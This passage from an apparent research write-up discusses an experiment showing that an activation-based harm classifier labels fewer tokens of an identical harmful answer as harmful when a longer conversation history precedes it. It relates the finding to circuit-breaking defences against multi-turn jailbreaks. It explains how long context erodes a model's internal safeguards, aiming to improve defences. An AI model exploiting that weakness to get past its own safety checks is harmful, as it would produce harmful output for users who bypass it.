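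In the second experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues took the final harmful answer from each of five successful conversations and fed it to the model with more or less of the preceding history. A small classifier used the model's internal activity to label each token of the answer as harmful or benign. It was more than 99% accurate on single exchanges. As the history grew, it tended to label fewer tokens harmful, even though the answer was word for word the same. Repeated attempts can't explain this change, because the model was not asked to answer again.

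This effect looks much like the slack in Li and colleagues' theorem, in that the same harmful text no longer resembles the training example when its context changes. The evidence covers only five conversations and one model family, and the classifier may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness. The effect also did not depend on splitting the history into turns, since the results were nearly identical when Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted the whole history into one user message. Training on a reply pair with a long history would therefore expose the model to the context that circuit breaking lacked, without a conversation-level reward.
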